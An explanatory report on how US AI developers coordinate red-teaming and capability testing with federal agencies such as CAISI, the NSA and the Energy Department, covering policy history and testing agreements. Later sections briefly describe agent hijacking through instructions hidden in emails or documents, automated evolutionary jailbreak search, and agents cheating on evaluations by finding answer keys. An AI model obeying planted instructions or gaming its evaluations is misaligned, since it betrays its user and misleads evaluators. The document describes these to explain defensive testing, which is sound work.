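# How AI companies coordinate red-teaming with US national security agencies

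## What does it mean to align red-teaming with national security priorities?

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, in order to find harmful capabilities or failures of its protections. Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, red-team them for many kinds of harm. Some of those harms are also matters of national security, above all help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. For these the US government increasingly expects developers to do part of the testing with federal agencies. Aligning red-teaming with national security priorities means, loosely, arranging a company's tests so that they serve the government's needs as well as the company's own. (The word has a different sense in "AI alignment", the research field that tries to make a model's aims match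 those of people.)

### Testing what a model can do and testing what holds it back

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes capability evaluations from red-teaming of safeguards. It is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISI. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do on tasks that matter for misuse, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or adding a classifier that screens conversations. Red-teaming tests whether an attacker could get past them. The draft rests partly on an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025, the same month the draft was issued, so it is a better guide to the concepts than to current policy.

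One practice cannot replace the other, as a harmless example shows. A newspaper might run a chat assistant for its puzzle page that is allowed to give hints but must never reveal the answers to the weekly prize crossword.

For the capability evaluation, the paper's engineers switch that rule off and give the model 50 unpublished crosswords. They help it as much as they can, with better instructions, a dictionary tool and several attempts at each grid. Suppose it completes 46. For the safeguard test, they switch the rule back on and ask experienced solvers to spend a week trying to get answers out of the assistant. One solver claims to be the crossword editor, and another asks for a seven-letter word for a small boat without mentioning the competition. Suppose they extract the complete solutions to five of the 50 grids.

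If the paper ran only the safeguard test, it would see the assistant decline most requests and might wrongly conclude that it cannot solve crosswords. A new trick that spread among readers could then expose all 46. If the paper ran only the capability evaluation, it would know that the model is strong but not whether readers can make use of that strength. A model that completes only two of 50 grids needs little protection, even if its safeguards are easy to bypass.

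Neither test measures uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what they could do with other available tools. If readers with a dictionary and a search engine already complete 40 of the grids, and readers who also have the unrestricted assistant complete 47, the uplift is seven grids, which is much less alarming than the figure of 46. The U.S. AI Safety Institute applies the same reasoning to what it calls marginal risk, and advises developers to judge a model against the tools that malicious people already have. Agreed ways of measuring uplift are still being developed. On 24 November 2026, CAISI asked for public comment on a draft about this in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the government's new term for AI, and NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

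For capability evaluations, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with quick automated tests, then using slower, more precise ones if the results look worrying or unclear. Evaluators should try to get the model's best performance by changing the prompts, adding software around it or training it further. If a determined attacker could put in more effort than they did, evaluators should account for that when they interpret the results. A team that attacks the safeguards needs a defined goal and at least as much information as a real attacker would have. It also needs protection from the developer's terms of service, which might otherwise forbid the attempt. The team should consider every level of access an attacker might have, from an ordinary online connection to possession of the model's parameters, which often lets an attacker train the refusals away.

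Testers cannot responsibly make a nerve agent to find out whether a model helps, so they use proxy tasks. The institute advises choosing proxies that are at least as easy as the real task. If a capable team fails at the proxy, that gives some assurance that it would also fail at the real task. If the team succeeds, the result is ambiguous, because a real attack also requires materials, equipment and a chain of other steps that the model may not help with.

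### Why each side needs the other

The company holds the model and knows how it was designed and trained. It also decides how the model first reaches the public, and only it can change the model. If the company keeps the model's parameters private, outsiders cannot run a proper capability evaluation unless the company prepares a version for them. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently provide it with models that have safeguards reduced or removed. When a test finds a weakness, the developer has to retrain the model, strengthen a classifier or hold back the release.

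The company often lacks knowledge of the threat. The U.S. AI Safety Institute pointed out that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and that a developer may have neither the expertise to assess such risks nor access to the people who do. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, is also better placed than a company to judge what a foreign intelligence service would want from the company's model. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, a web page on the agency's AI security unit, advertises "extensive threat insights" and intelligence-driven collaboration with industry. This is the agency's own account of what it offers, and it does not show how much of this knowledge reaches developers.

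The government is also responsible for defence, so it has a reason to want early access to a model even if the company changes nothing. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), directs agencies to harden federal networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools. It also directs them to form a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates the patches. If an agency learns weeks before release that a new model is unusually good at finding such flaws, it can use that time to fix them.

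The exchange carries risks for the company. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress on the order, warns that participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of earlier red-teaming. It adds that a store of sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The company and the agencies also don't always want the same thing, since the agencies are customers as well as testers. The Congressional Research Service also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the national security enterprise (the defence, intelligence, nuclear and homeland security agencies) to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to its staff. "National security priorities" therefore include getting powerful models quickly, which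 can conflict with taking time to test them.

### The bodies a developer meets

A developer that tests with the US government may deal with any of these:

- CAISI, within NIST, is industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI and, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, in which experts from other agencies can join through its TRAINS Taskforce.
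- The NSA AI Security Center works with industry to protect the AI in national security systems and in the defence industry from attack, theft and tampering.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure to defend theirs.
- The Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, has under the June memorandum a duty to work with industry on the security of advanced AI, which the Congressional Research Service says could include joint testing.
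- The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and its head advises on which models Executive Order 14409 should cover.

These remits overlap, which could lead to disputes between agencies. They also mix two meanings of security. The NSA centre exists mainly to protect AI systems from attackers, whereas most of the tests described above concern attackers who use AI systems against something else. The distinction is not strict, because when the NSA announced the centre, the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* listed evaluation methods among the things the centre would develop.

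Two of the five have changed their names. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST (2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

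The 2026 change is to terminology. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one, and that the order places no duties on private companies. CAISI's published tasks under its newest name are almost word for word those the U.S. Department of Commerce listed under the previous one. Agencies need not correct older documents, so all three of CAISI's names still appear. The NSA may change more substantially. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) relayed a report from an unnamed source that the agency would reorganise from October around new mission centres, including one for AI.

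### Four things that alignment can mean

A company and an agency that say they work together on testing may have agreed on very little or a great deal. It helps to distinguish between agreement on risks, methods, thresholds and action.

Agreement on risks means that both sides test for the same dangers. This is the easiest kind of agreement to reach, yet the government's own documents do not share a single list. NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" CAISI focuses on. The 2025 draft guidelines were broader, also covering radiological and nuclear weapons, sexual imagery of children, and intimate images made without consent. The model assessments under June's Executive Order 14409 cover only cyber capabilities. A developer that tests thoroughly for biological risk is therefore aligned with CAISI's priorities, but the order does not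 apply to that testing.

Agreement on methods means that both sides test for a danger in comparable ways. Without it, two competent teams can report different results for the same model because one questioned the finished product while the other trained a version without safeguards to do its best. In the crossword case, the model might complete 20 grids instead of 46 without the dictionary tool and repeated attempts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wanted developers to describe each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, but secrecy limits this. Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and has agencies share the resulting assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn how its model scored without knowing enough about the test to repeat it.

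Agreement on thresholds means that both sides set the same limit on what is acceptable. People can agree on a measurement but disagree about whether the result is acceptable. The puzzle editor may tolerate five leaked solutions, while the sponsor who pays for the prize objects to even one. The 2025 draft largely left this judgement to developers, who were to weigh risks against their own organisation's tolerance. The June order adds an official threshold for cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", the category for which the order seeks early government access. A developer may keep its own threshold alongside the official one, but outsiders have no good way to compare the two because the government's measuring process is classified.

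Agreement on action means that a red-teaming result changes what the company or agencies do. The company might fix the model, delay it, restrict who can use it, or release it as it stands while agencies prepare their defences. The published commitments are weakest on this point. CAISI describes its agreements as driving "voluntary product improvements", and Executive Order 14409 states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. However, the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

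Any of these can exist without the others. A company might run the government's tests as asked, accept the scores and release the model unchanged because its own threshold is higher. Another might fix a flaw that federal testers found but disagree with them about how serious it was. The announcement of a testing agreement is good evidence that the two sides agree on some of the risks to test for, and probably on some methods. Evidence about thresholds and action has to come from other sources, such as the terms of the agreement or a record of what the company changed after a test.

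## Where did the expectation that developers work with security agencies come from?

The expectation began in July 2023 as a voluntary promise by seven companies. A presidential order made part of it legally binding from October 2023 to January 2025, and since then it has been voluntary again. The dangers the government wants tested have changed much less than the legal requirements.

### The promises of July 2023

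Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the promises, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The first was to have both staff and outsiders red-team major new models for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. Companies were to pay particular attention to whether a model made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to get (nuclear weapons are not listed) and whether it helped people find and exploit software flaws. They were also to look at what the model could do with tools, whether it could copy itself, and whether it was biased.

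The companies agreed to use "independent domain experts", who did not have to come from the government, and the text gives no agency a right to test anything. Under the second commitment, the companies would set up or join a forum for sharing standards and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and would "engage closely with governments" in doing so. Most of the companies already red-teamed their own models, but KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that they had never before all agreed to let outside experts test them before release.

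The commitments were not binding, and their scope was narrow. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company whose new model only matched GPT-4 had not committed to red-teaming it. White House officials saw the commitments as a stopgap. KTVZ reported that Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, called them "a bridge to where we need to go."

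The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still asking whether Congress should require testing before release, so that condition has not been met at the federal level. No president can rescind the promises, because the companies made them.

### The order that compelled reports

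President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Much of it assigned tasks to agencies. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines to help developers red-team their models. The Department of Energy had to develop tools for checking whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, biological or chemical threat, or threaten critical infrastructure.

Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing, or clearly meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through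 deception. A model with these capabilities met the definition even if it had safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting them.

A definition based on capability is hard to apply before a model has finished training. The order therefore set a temporary threshold based on computing power, covering any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order also made computing clusters reportable, starting at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would need at least 11 or 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

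A company above the limit had to report on:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's parameters, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Until NIST's guidance was ready, the last item covered the results of any tests the company had chosen to run on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre critical of the order, described section 4.2 as imposing "AI model testing and reporting requirements". That overstates the interim rule but better describes what was to follow, when companies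 would report how their models performed in tests based on NIST's guidance. Even then, section 4.2 set no pass mark and gave no agency the power to stop a release.

The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to secure what the country's defence needs. The order invoked it to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This was an unusual legal basis for a document that also dealt with discrimination and job losses, a contrast the Mercatus Center noted. The reporting duty was also fragile, because Congress had passed no law specifically requiring these reports and the next president could revoke the order.

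### The memorandum that divided up the work

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, settled which agency should test for what. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024. It was an instruction to agencies and placed no duty on companies; where it mentions testing by Commerce, the word "voluntary" is nearly always attached. Its division of labour was as follows:

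- CAISI, then still the AI Safety Institute, became the government's primary point of contact for developers. It would lead unclassified testing before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for a model's ability to act autonomously.
- The NSA AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how far a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations.
- The Department of Energy, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, took nuclear and radiological risks. It was to build facilities that could run classified tests, along with the legal and technical means of moving a company's private model into them.
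- For classified tests of biological and chemical risks, Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI had 210 days to write a roadmap. Among other things it had to consider how to prevent anyone from mistaking a test for the development of a weapon.

The Department of Energy received the most specific instructions. It had 180 days to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, and it had to finish that evaluation within 30 days of receiving the model. It would test the model roughly as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make the model more dangerous.

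Other agencies had to send CAISI the results of their evaluations within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, CAISI would tell the developer, so a company tested by several agencies would hear from only one office. The agency that wanted to use a model for national security work, rather than CAISI, would judge whether it was suitable.

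CAISI also had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". This was a modest target because, as FedScoop noted, the institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The timing was a bigger problem, since the first deadline for building these testing capabilities fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office, and the next administration would decide whether to meet any of them.

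### What the new administration revoked, and what it asked for

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of 78 actions he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation ended the duty to report red-team results. CIO Dive later reported that Trump had called that duty overly burdensome and harmful to innovation.

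NSM-25 was not among the 78 actions Trump rescinded. He told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum of the previous four years and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. NSM-25's testing roles therefore remained in effect, under review, after the order that had called for the memorandum was rescinded.

Trump commissioned a new policy three days later, and the White House published it on 23 July as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Georgetown University's CSET attributes the plan to the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The plan dismissed Order 14110 as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The think tank CNAS reproduces the passage in *Noteworthy* (2025), with comments from its researchers.

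The White House's AI Action Plan has a section whose title calls for the US government to lead the way in testing frontier models for national security risks. *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) highlights the plan's warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI was to lead the evaluations and work closely with the companies that build the models. *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, from the research institute IAPS, noted CAISI's leading role with approval.

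The plan only made recommendations to agencies, so it did not bind developers. Steptoe, a law firm, noted that CAISI cannot issue regulations but thought CAISI's findings might lead other regulators to act. Bullock expected the plan's value to depend on the orders and agency decisions that followed.

### Is any of the 2024 memorandum still in force?

Judging by the published texts, NSM-25 is no longer in force. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance", with no exception for section 3.3, which held the testing roles. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also reads it as a complete replacement. The wording implies that NSM-25 had survived the 2025 review, at least in part, and so had remained formally in force for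 more than 16 months under Trump.

An agency may have received a similar task in a classified document, since NSM-25 had a classified annex and NSPM-11 calls for a new one. The rescission cancelled an instruction but did not change the agencies' legal powers, so the Department of Energy or the NSA can still test a model that a company offers them.

"Replaces" is also too strong a word for what NSPM-11 does about testing by Commerce. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce, and its text does not mention CAISI. It does provide for joint red-team exercises between security agencies and "willing" companies, but as one way of protecting American AI from theft and attack.

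### What survived the change of administration

Testing for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risk remained policy when Trump succeeded Biden. All four risks appear in Biden's Order 14110 and NSM-25 and in Trump's Action Plan. Commerce also kept the institute as the single contact point when renaming it CAISI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces CAISI's current model testing directly to the process set up under Biden.

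CAISI now has less formal backing as the contact point, however. The presidential memorandum NSM-25 had directed the security agencies to send their results to CAISI and to speak to developers through it. With that memorandum gone, CAISI's position rests mainly on its mandate from Commerce and on the Action Plan's recommendations. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that Executive Order 14409 gives Commerce only a consultative role in designing the classified tests. Nuclear testing also has less formal backing, because NSPM-11 has no published equivalent of the 30-day evaluation that NSM-25 required from the Department of Energy.

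The reporting duty is no longer in effect, and Order 14409, which relies on voluntary cooperation, does not restore it. Under that duty, companies would have had to tell the government their test results, which large models they planned to train, and how well they protected the models' parameters.

Much of the wider safety agenda was also dropped. Order 14110's definition of red-teaming included the search for discriminatory outputs, and NSM-25 called for CAISI's tests to address privacy, bias and freedom of expression where appropriate. By contrast, the Action Plan called for NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The seven companies had cited that framework in 2023 as an example of a shared standard. Steptoe noted that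 CAISI also had a new task, to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

### Did policy move from safety to security?

The Congressional Research Service sees an "apparent shift" from AI safety under Order 14110 to AI security in the orders that followed. Its example of safety is trying to give AI human values, and its example of security is protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

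This is right as a description of the whole policy. Order 14110 also covered workers, consumers, civil rights and privacy, whereas Order 14409 concentrates on cybersecurity.

That description fits red-teaming policy less well. Order 14110 placed only one duty on companies' test results, and it had little to do with human values. The duty rested on a defence statute, and its interim list began with biological weapons and software flaws. The order also required companies to report how they protected their models from attackers, which is exactly what the Congressional Research Service means by security. The evaluations in the Action Plan are mostly about people using AI to attack something else, not about "protecting AI from external threats". The larger change for developers in January 2025 was that they no longer had a duty to report and were instead invited to cooperate.

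The 2023 commitments, Order 14110 and NSM-25 all covered models that might copy themselves, act maliciously on their own or escape human control. The place of this safety concern has become less certain. NIST does not mention such behaviour among its current examples of the risks CAISI focuses on, though these are only examples. NSPM-11 requires AI to be "steerable, and controllable", but only the AI that the national security enterprise adopts.

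## How do the Commerce Department's testing agreements work?

CAISI tests unreleased models under written agreements that it negotiates separately with each developer. Five companies have them: OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. CAISI gives the companies confidential feedback, and each company still decides whether to release its models.

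### Who has signed

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. CAISI would receive "access to major new models" before and after public release, and CAISI and the companies would study how to measure and reduce risks. CAISI also planned to work with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to suggest safety improvements.

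When CAISI announced the three newer agreements on 5 May 2026, it said it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. It did not say what had changed or name the earlier partners, but MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2024 announcement refers to "safety risks", while the 2026 one refers to national security, mentions classified settings and evaluators from other agencies, and adds the aim of understanding "the state of international AI competition". Agencies choose what to stress in press releases, so some of these differences may not reflect changes in the terms.

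The May agreements were an expansion, but CAISI's agreements with two leading developers were already 20 months old, and the Action Plan had called for evaluations of this kind the previous July. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) nevertheless called the May agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its own announcement of the May agreements from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found on 11 May that the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's site. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* noted that the department had not explained the removal, and that the removal did not necessarily mean the end of the programme. NIST, part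 of the same department, kept its version online, and CAISI had also announced the agreements in an email bulletin. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two unnamed sources who said CAISI was testing frontier models as before.

Meta has not signed a testing agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that all five major frontier labs were now taking part, a count that excludes Meta. In June the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government was pressing Meta to sign. Herald Business, which relayed the report, described Meta as the only major US developer outside the arrangement. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

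Meta has since been invited to a White House meeting on voluntary cyber tests, as Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) reported on 4 August. On 29 September it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement that, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, does not require its signatories to do anything. Neither is an agreement with CAISI, and by early December neither Meta nor NIST appeared to have announced one.

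### The legal form and what it leaves open

NIST (2026) classed CAISI's agreements with frontier developers as memoranda of understanding in slides for its outside advisory committee. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do, usually without giving either the right to sue if the other doesn't do it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the first two agreements as not legally binding. The three newer agreements are probably memoranda too, but the slides, from March 2026, predate them, and CAISI called them simply "agreements" in its May announcement.

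NIST's slides list what the memoranda provide:

- privileged access to models before and after release;
- confidential sharing of results, so that the developer can improve its safeguards and both sides can improve their tests;
- a waiver of the developer's terms of service, so that testers may "jailbreak and probe for security issues".

Jailbreaking a model means getting around its safeguards. Without the waiver, a tester could lose access mid-test or be in breach of contract.

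The confidentiality seems to limit publication more than circulation within the government. According to the same NIST slides, one goal of the TRAINS Taskforce is to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". One of those agencies, the NSA, collects foreign intelligence, so a company can't assume that the agencies will use a newly found weakness only to get it fixed. The published summaries mention no restriction on other uses.

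Those summaries do not cover intellectual property either, which leaves open questions such as whether CAISI may use an attack it discovered on one company's model to test a competitor's, and who owns a test that CAISI and a developer design together. CAISI also has secrets to protect, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model on them. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

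The published descriptions of the agreements don't require a company to wait for CAISI's results, fix what CAISI finds or delay a release. It is also unclear which models count as "major new models", the phrase used in the 2024 announcement, and who decides. Transformer concluded that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Other parts of the government can pressure a developer, as they did with Anthropic in June 2026, but Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision.

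### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer with an agreement is preparing to release a new model, and CAISI wants to know whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon. NIST describes the components of such an evaluation but not their order, so the sequence below is an inference. Each step has its own label.

1. CAISI chooses the risk area (partly documented). NIST lists cyber, chemical and biological capabilities as the subjects of CAISI's national security evaluations. CAISI also runs automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. How it chooses among these for a particular model is not public. Since cooperation is voluntary, the developer presumably has a say.

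2. CAISI assembles the test material (documented). Some of it comes from outside organisations, such as the research institute RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, which share private benchmarks (standardised sets of test questions). In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, which it had built with CAISI. As FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it, DualChem has 600 expert-written questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. Scale held the data back from developers, because a model that has already seen a test can score well without having the skill. That CAISI would use DualChem on an unreleased model is an inference.

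3. The developer gives CAISI access before release (documented). The technical route is not public. For unclassified tests, a connection to the developer's own servers seems likeliest, because the model's parameters then stay with the company.

4. CAISI tests what the model can do, and how well its safeguards hold (partly documented). CAISI says that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These show how much chemistry the model knows when it does not refuse. The waiver in the memoranda lets testers attack the protected version as well. NIST does not say that every evaluation includes both.

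5. Testers move to a classified setting if the questions require it (partly documented). The agreements "support" such testing, according to CAISI, but it has not said how often this happens. In the chemical example, the reason would be that the questions or the correct answers reveal something secret about weapons.

6. Experts from other agencies take part (documented as an option). CAISI says that evaluators from across the government "may participate" and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

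7. CAISI sends its findings to the developer in confidence (documented). The form is not public, and neither is the time it takes. If part of the test was classified, the developer's staff might receive only a summary, which is an inference.

8. The developer decides what to change and whether to release (documented). CAISI describes any improvements as voluntary.

9. CAISI tests the model again after release (partly documented). The agreements provide for assessment after deployment. It would make sense for CAISI to retest when the developer has fixed a flaw or when users discover a new way around the safeguards, but NIST has not published what prompts a second test.

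CAISI has automated some of its attacks. NIST describes work on hijacking AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. An attacker hides an instruction in an email or document, and the agent reads it and follows the attacker instead of its user. To study this, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

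A second system searches for attacks that work. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which generally produces many variants of an attack, keeps the most successful ones, alters them and tries again. CAISI then compares models by how much searching it takes to break them. A fixed list of known attacks can't measure this, since a model might resist everything on the list and still fail against a slightly reworded version. NIST warns that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt. In its slides, NIST presents the system as a way to compare American and Chinese models, and does not say whether CAISI also uses it to test American models before release.

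Evaluators also have to check how a model reached a high score, because an agent that finds the answer key may score as well as one that can do the work. CAISI has published research on how AI agents try to cheat on standard evaluations.

### What the TRAINS Taskforce adds

CAISI created the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including its cyber agency, CISA), and the National Institutes of Health.

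By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Members contribute expertise and technical facilities, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

The taskforce covers more subjects than CAISI's own national security evaluations. When it was founded, its remit included radiological and nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, as well as cyber, chemical and biological risks. The Department of Energy's laboratories have nuclear weapons specialists, which a centre within a standards institute is unlikely to have itself. Ten of these laboratories joined, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024).

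Without the taskforce, a developer might have to negotiate access with each agency separately and prepare a version of the model for each. The drawback of testing together is that more people learn about the model's weaknesses.

NIST presented the taskforce as a way to carry out NSM-25, the memorandum that President Trump rescinded in June 2026. The taskforce seems to have continued after that, because CAISI's page under its newest name still mentions it. The number of member agencies is a poor guide to how much they contribute to a given test, since one agency might send a team for a month while another might comment on a draft.

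### How deep does the access go, and how long does it last?

What testers can learn depends on what the company gives them. Four forms of access matter, and the public evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Form of access | What testers can learn | Public evidence that CAISI gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The protected model, with the terms of service waived | Whether an attacker can get past the safeguards | NIST lists the waiver among the terms of the memoranda |
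| A version with reduced or removed safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | CAISI says developers provide this frequently |
| The model in a classified environment | How it performs on secret test material | CAISI says the agreements support this, without saying how often it happens |
| The model's parameters | What an attacker could do by training a stolen copy further | NIST's descriptions of the agreements do not mention it |

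Whether safeguards are "reduced" or "removed" affects the results. If a model still refuses one chemistry question in five, evaluators may mistake those refusals for inability and underestimate the model's capabilities. They don't have the parameters needed to retrain the model to stop refusing, so they rely on the developer to accurately describe the version it provides.

Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company's agreement covers work to test its frontier models and "assess safeguards". CAISI's announcement is mostly about capabilities, but Crampton's statement is evidence that at least one of the May agreements also covers safeguards. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with UK AISI.

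None of CAISI's announcements gives a minimum testing period. The length matters because a set of automated questions may take days, while skilled people may need weeks to find a way around a safeguard. It also affects how much time the company has to act on the results. If a developer hands over a model ten days before launch and CAISI reports a serious flaw eight days later, the company has two days to fix it or has to postpone the launch. A separate process under Executive Order 14409 provides for up to 30 days of government access, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but that figure is not a term of CAISI's agreements.

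Transformer looked at two system cards from 2026, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models. Developers publish these reports to describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Both cards list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that UK AISI, which has far more money and staff than CAISI, has been better at testing.

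That may be right, but the cards are weak evidence about how much access CAISI had. The developer decides what goes into a card, and CAISI shares its results in confidence. CAISI may also have focused on testing capabilities, which would not produce a list of vulnerabilities, or have found flaws it could not discuss publicly. The two institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, so a finding credited to one may draw on the other's work. Still, readers can learn more from the cards about what the British government found in these American models than about what the American government found.

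### What "more than 40 evaluations" means

CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. If all the evaluations came after the first agreements in August 2024, CAISI averaged about two a month. This is good evidence that the agreements led to regular testing and that developers were willing to share models before release.

The figure shows little about quality, partly because CAISI did not define what it was counting. If it tested 10 models in four risk areas each, it could report 10 evaluations or 40. It could also count an afternoon of automated questions and a month of expert red-teaming as one evaluation each. The total may combine testing before release, assessment after release and "other research", which are all mentioned in the sentence before the figure. It may also include evaluations of Chinese models, which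 CAISI tests without agreements with their developers.

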